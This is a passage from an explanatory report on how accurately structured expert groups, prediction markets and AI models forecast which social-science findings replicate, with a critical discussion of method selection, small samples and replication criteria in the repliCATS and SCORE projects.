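Hanea and colleagues compared 21 methods on three sets of predictions. One set came from the 2019 trial, and the other two came from the IARPA tournament in which the Melbourne team had refined its protocol. The first tournament set contained answers from Melbourne's own IDEA groups, on questions where 19% of the events happened. The second contained forecasts of 304 events, 26% of which happened, by members of the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament. For each question, the researchers drew random sets of ten forecasts from Good Judgment's 4,844 forecasters. Both tournament sets lacked quiz scores and coded reasons, and the Good Judgment forecasters had not given bounds. The main comparison therefore covers 15 methods, only six of which work on the Good Judgment data.

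Besides the Brier score and AUC, they measured calibration and informativeness. Predictions are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims given an 80% chance of replicating do replicate. Predictions are informative if they are far from 50%, whether or not they are right.

The beta-transformed mean did best overall, ranking at or near the top on at least three of the four measures in each dataset. In each dataset, the plain mean was among the worst on at least two measures, and the median was among the worst on at least one. In the trial, four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used interval width in some way. Weighting by reasons gave relatively poor Brier scores, perhaps because the written comments captured only part of people's reasoning.

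The differences between methods were small, though. Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 in the trial, from 0.09 to 0.10 for the IDEA groups in the tournament, and from 0.06 to 0.08 for Good Judgment, so no method beat the mean or the median by more than about 0.04 in the trial or 0.02 elsewhere. The next table gives results for six methods on the trial's 25 claims. The figures for the change-of-mind and Bayesian methods come from Gould and colleagues, and the rest from Wilkinson and Gould.

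| Method | AUC | Brier score | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.94 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Weighted by interval width | 0.93 | 0.14 | 84% |
| Weighted by quiz score | 0.94 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Weighted by breadth of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Weighted by change of mind | 0.96 | 0.15 | 88% |
| Basic Bayesian method | 0.87 | 0.14 | 80% |

The difference between 84% and 88% is one claim out of 25. The AUC differences are almost as small. Pairing each of the 13 claims that replicated with each of the 12 that did not gives 156 pairs to rank. The quiz weights ranked one more pair correctly than the plain mean did, and the interval weights ranked one fewer.

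The beta-transformed mean can improve on the plain mean's Brier score but not on its AUC or classification accuracy, because the transformation never changes the order of the claims or moves a score across 50%. It can improve the Brier score only by moving predictions further from 50%, which helps when the group is usually right. For example, it turns a mean of 70% into 94%. If the claim replicates, the squared error falls from 0.09 to less than 0.01, but if it doesn't, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.88. The change therefore lowers the average error only if more than about 82% of such claims replicate. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the method will do poorly where classification accuracy is low. In their three datasets, the plain mean classified at least 84% of claims correctly.

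### The risk of choosing a method afterwards

Several of the methods also had an advantage because the team had already seen the data used to test them. Hanea and colleagues chose the beta parameters that performed best on each dataset, then scored the method on the same outcomes. They had already found in the trial data that accuracy was linked with breadth of reasoning and with extreme estimates, two of the proxies they later tested on the same data. The team had developed KitchSinkWAgg using its own IDEA groups' tournament answers, which were also one of the test sets.

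Prior knowledge may have helped too. Wilkinson and Gould now think many participants in the trial probably knew some or all of the replication results, because the examples included infamous studies. Someone who knows a result will tend to give a narrow interval and an estimate on the correct side of 50%, which favours both interval weights and the beta transformation. Neither method would have this advantage on claims whose outcomes nobody knows.

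A formula that works for the trial's 25 people per claim may also be erratic for a SCORE group of four or five. The team partly accounted for this in the software by setting the default beta parameters to 6, a value it chose after testing with random sets of five answers per claim from the trial.

A more general problem is that, with 21 methods and 25 claims, one method is likely to look good by luck. Anyone who picks the best-scoring method after seeing the outcomes and reports only its score will overstate how accurate the groups were. The temptation to do so is considerable because the repliCATS groups' classification accuracy in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the method. Researchers usually guard against this by naming one method before the outcomes arrive or by reporting the results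 of every method.

In the 2021 comparison, Hanea and colleagues named no main method in advance and described none of their results as definitive. Gould and colleagues mention a preregistration only for BayPRIORsAgg, and according to a note in their draft, the software used the mean instead of the preregistered median. The ranking of methods is therefore safest to treat as a source of ideas to test on new replications. The comparison gives no strong reason to prefer any of the more complex formulas to a plain mean, and Hanea and colleagues doubt that the results justify the extra work of collecting quiz scores and similar information.

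### From 22 methods to 38

The number of methods has kept growing. In May 2021 the team announced 22 in repliCATS's *A SCORE of pre-prints*. The draft by Gould and colleagues describes 28, and Wilkinson and Gould counted 29 in the software in June 2026. The 2026 *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains scores from 38. Many of the additions are variations on earlier ideas. One applies the beta transformation to all scores except those near 50%, and another gives more weight to people whose intervals became narrower after discussion. Adding variants makes it more likely that some method will do well by luck.

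The software, aggreCAT, is a free package for R, a programming language that many scientists use for statistics. The team wrote it to calculate thousands of scores in batches for SCORE and later adapted it to other kinds of expert judgment. A user supplies a table of people's answers and names a method, and the package returns a score for each claim and the number of people whose answers it used. If the outcomes are known, it can also calculate the AUC, Brier score and classification accuracy. The package includes the trial's answers and outcomes, so anyone can repeat much of the comparison. Gould and colleagues suggest running several methods to see whether the result depends on the choice, but they do not say which method to use in which circumstances.

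## How accurate the predictions were when new replications came in

Some participants in the 2019 trial may have known the replication results. Two later tests avoided this problem by using new replications, and accuracy was lower in both than in the trial. The first covered early research on the COVID-19 pandemic, and the second covered the main set of 3,000 claims.

### Claims from COVID-19 preprints

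In April and May 2020, SCORE researchers collected 100 preprints about people's behavior during the pandemic, on subjects such as conspiracy beliefs and social distancing. They took one claim from each. Policymakers were using such work before any journal had reviewed it, so a quick and reliable way to judge it would have been valuable.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes two sets of people who judged the claims on the repliCATS website. The 98 "experienced" participants had all worked with repliCATS before, and most were graduate students or early-career researchers. The 88 "beginners" were undergraduates. Both sets worked in groups of four to six and discussed the claims only in writing. Two experienced groups and two beginner groups judged each claim.

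Research teams volunteered to replicate 35 of the claims. The main analysis kept the 29 replications that had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. Of these, 19 succeeded, so predicting success for every claim would have been right 66% of the time.

Experience did not improve accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to. After discussion, the average experienced participant was right 61% of the time and the average beginner 69%. Pooling the estimates within each group narrowed the gap. Two experienced groups and two beginner groups assessed each of 29 claims. The experienced groups got 37 of their 58 predictions right (64%), and the beginner groups got 38 of 58 (66%). Predicting that every claim would replicate would also have got 38 right.

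Participants estimated the overall replication rate well but were poor at predicting which claims would replicate. The experienced participants' estimates implied that 65% of the claims would replicate, almost exactly the true figure. The correlation between estimates and outcomes was 0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners, and neither was statistically significant.

The study nevertheless concludes that both groups had some ability to beat chance. This conclusion rests largely on a score equal to 1 minus the gap between estimate and outcome, so answering 50% to everything scores 0.50. Experienced participants scored 0.57 and beginners 0.58. However, someone who knew only the base rate and answered 66% to everything would have scored about 0.55, which is within the margin of error of both results.

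### A market and a p-value rule

Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at the contractor Amentum, forecast the same 100 claims. The team first ran a survey, with an average of 37 people per claim, and paid the forecasters whose answers it expected to be most accurate. It then ran a market with an average of 16 traders per claim. The team set each starting price from the p-value in the original preprint: 80% for a p-value of 0.001 or less, 40% for one between 0.001 and 0.01, and 30% for anything higher.

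| Forecast of the 29 replications | Classification accuracy | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 66% | none |
| repliCATS, experienced groups | 64% | 0.25 |
| repliCATS, beginner groups | 66% | 0.18 |
| Final market price | 69% | 0.41 |
| Survey average | 72% | 0.49 |
| Five top-ranked survey forecasters | 76% | 0.41 |
| Starting price, from the p-value alone | 76% | 0.47 |

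The p-value rule was right about 22 claims, and the market was right about 20 after trading. The repliCATS participants could usually see the p-value too, so they had information that alone would have given 76% accuracy. The gap between 66% and 76% is only three claims out of 29, and the two teams may have calculated their correlations differently, so the table doesn't support a firm ranking. It does show that a forecasting method has to beat simple statistical rules, as well as chance, to justify the hours people spend on it.

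Evidence from other replication projects also favours simple rules. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) uses 70 studies to compare market prices with "predictive power", a statistical estimate of the chance that a finding will replicate. Both predicted the outcomes well, but the market prices were too optimistic. The paper recommends predictive power as a cheap alternative to markets.

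### The main SCORE test

In the larger test, repliCATS and Replication Markets both forecast whether the 3,000 claims from Phase 1 would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 37 high-powered replications.

| Team | AUC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) | 68% (59% to 78%) |
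| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 73% (68% to 76%) |

Each team used several methods to turn people's answers into a forecast. The first figure in each cell is the median result across those methods, and the brackets give the lowest and highest. For repliCATS, the median corresponds to 25 correct predictions out of 37, the lowest to 22 and the highest to 29.

The brackets leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the small number of replications. A standard 95% confidence interval for 25 correct out of 37 runs from about 51% to 80%. If about half the claims replicated, the interval around an AUC of 0.76 would run from about 0.60 to 0.92. Replication Markets predicted roughly two more claims correctly than repliCATS, which is no evidence that markets work better than structured groups.

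How impressive 68% is depends on the base rate, meaning the share of the 37 claims that replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.5% of replications succeeded among all the Phase 1 papers that SCORE teams replicated. If the 37 had a similar rate, always guessing the same outcome would have been right about half the time, and the groups clearly did better than that. If 60% of them replicated, always predicting success would have been right about 22 claims, only three fewer than the groups. The AUC is better evidence because it does not depend on the base rate, and it shows that the groups had a moderate ability to tell which claims would replicate.

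The organisers had planned a much larger test. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) told prospective forecasters that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random for replication. SCORE chose papers at random but could replicate only those for which it found willing researchers with the right skills and resources. It completed replications of 139 Phase 1 papers, far more than the 37 used to score the forecasts. The forecasts and replication results are now public, so other researchers may be able to run a larger test.

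Press coverage has made the results look somewhat better than this. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, and Brown's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* repeats the 76% to 78% range. The release appears to have swapped the teams, since the preprint gives 78% for repliCATS and 76% for Replication Markets. Both figures are for each team's best method, so the medians are a better guide.

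These accuracy rates are also lower than some forecasters had hoped. Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, noted that markets in four earlier projects had correctly predicted 73% of 103 replications. He thought 80% to 90% should be possible, partly because those markets had been one-off events in which traders got no feedback. On the 37 SCORE replications, Replication Markets' median was again 73%.

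### Why accuracy fell from 84%

Some of the fall in accuracy, from 84% of 25 claims to 68% of 37, may be due to chance, because the difference is not statistically significant with so few claims. But there are also good reasons to expect a real decline.

One possible reason for the gap is that SCORE used a single small group for each claim instead of pooling 25 people. This can explain only part of it, because the SCORE groups were less accurate than even the average individual in the trial, who was right 75% of the time.

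Prior knowledge probably explains some of the rest, since participants could not half-remember the results of replications that had not yet been done. It is unclear how many points prior knowledge added in the trial.

The trial's claims also came mostly from psychology, the judges' own field, whereas only about a quarter of the SCORE papers did. Claims from fields such as education and sociology are harder to replicate uniformly, because researchers often have to find another existing dataset instead of rerunning the study.

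In the COVID-19 study, experienced groups were right 72% of the time when a replication collected new data, but only 54% of the time when it used existing data. Participants had been asked to imagine a direct replication, so they may have been answering a slightly different question. But beginners did better on replications with existing data (69%) than on those with new data (63%), and only 13 of the replications used existing data. In SCORE as a whole, the two kinds of replication succeeded about equally often.

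The COVID-19 study suggests other reasons that apply mainly to the pandemic. Hardly anyone could claim expertise in subjects such as humour among Italians during lockdown. Conditions also changed quickly, so a true finding about social distancing in April 2020 might no longer have held when someone tested it again.

Written discussion may have been less useful than talking face to face. In Rotterdam, discussion made most participants more accurate. In the COVID-19 study, the accuracy of beginner groups rose from 59% to 66% between rounds, but that of experienced groups fell from 69% to 64%. These are changes of four and three predictions out of 58, so they may be noise. Still, they give little reason to assume that the benefit of facilitated discussion in a room carries over to comments on a website, which is how groups assessed most of the Phase 1 claims.

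Prior knowledge and the wider range of claims seem the most important of these explanations, because group size cannot account for the whole gap and the evidence on written discussion is limited. Both suggest that users should expect accuracy closer to 68% than to 84% for an unfamiliar finding.

### Whether one replication settles a claim

All these accuracy figures count a prediction as correct if it matches the replication result, but a replication can be wrong too. Suppose a group correctly judges whether an effect is real for 75% of claims, and one replication in ten gives the wrong answer, regardless of whether the group was right. The group's measured accuracy would be 70%.

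The yes-or-no criterion also hides large differences between failures. One COVID-19 preprint reported a correlation of 0.81 among 64 people, and the replication found −0.01 among 700. Another replication found an effect in the original direction with a p-value of 0.07, just above the threshold of 0.05. Both counted as failures, so a prediction of a 60% chance of replication would be equally wrong for either claim.

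SCORE's overall replication rate depends on how it is calculated. Teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 55% of the claims replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. When each paper counts equally, the rate is 49%, and another 10% of papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

The SCORE researchers then applied 12 other criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. The strictest criterion was whether the original effect fell within the replication's confidence interval. The most lenient pooled the original and new data, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. repliCATS had asked participants about significance and direction, so it is fair to score their predictions by the usual criterion. But a high confidence score doesn't indicate how large the effect is. The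 median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

López-Nicolás (2026) tested the 13 criteria in *Evaluation of replication success* on simulated studies with characteristics like those in SCORE. At typical sample sizes, no criterion could reliably establish whether a finding had replicated, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. López-Nicolás also combined each SCORE replication with its original study, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs gave evidence of some effect, compared with the 55% of claims that replicated by the usual criterion. Some claims that failed to replicate may therefore reflect real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported.

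This uncertainty makes the forecasters' true ability harder to measure, but it doesn't explain all their errors. The SCORE replications had a median power of more than 99% to detect an effect of the original size, so they would rarely have missed an effect that large. Errors in the replications lower measured accuracy on average, but they could also make a forecaster look better by luck on a few claims.

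Replicability is also only one aspect of a finding's credibility. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, education had the highest replication rate of any field, at 63%, but the lowest rate of reproducing the original result from the original data, at 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate, at 43%, but 70% of its results were reproduced. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The same study found that correlations between replication outcomes and the various human and machine predictions ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of only 0.23.

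### Machine predictions

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that SCORE's three automated systems all failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. One was a prediction market with bots as traders, and the others used techniques such as analysing the structure of a paper's arguments. The researchers had designed the systems to predict human experts' assessments, and the systems reproduced the overall spread of those assessments moderately well, but a system that learns from human forecasts also learns the mistakes in them.

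These systems predate the general use of large language models. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told Brown that the Center took advantage of SCORE's replication results still being unpublished. In 2025 it opened the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition in which teams used current AI methods to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate.

In the first round, ten teams assessed 132 SCORE claims, and none had a Brier score better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The organisers then released those outcomes for teams to train on. In the second round, 15 teams assessed 130 more SCORE claims, and every team's best model beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same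 claims, depending on which attempts and claims you compare.

The third and final round, in 2026, was less successful. Only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science. Claims that the models rated in the top fifth still replicated more often than those in the bottom fifth, at 61% compared with 29%. In the second round, the figures were 78% and 33%. The main problem was poor calibration, as the claims rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted.

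The change of material may explain much of this. The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and 46% of them replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the first two rounds. Models trained on the earlier outcomes may have predicted too many successes. Six of the teams were also new. Before the final round, the Center for Open Science had said that automated prediction would be a practical way of evaluating research only if models consistently scored below 0.20.

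The second-round medians are lower than the repliCATS medians of 0.76 for AUC and 68% for accuracy, but the claims were different and the repliCATS figures are based on only 37 replications. The competition results also use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, which overstates the machines' accuracy just as quoting 78% overstates that of repliCATS.
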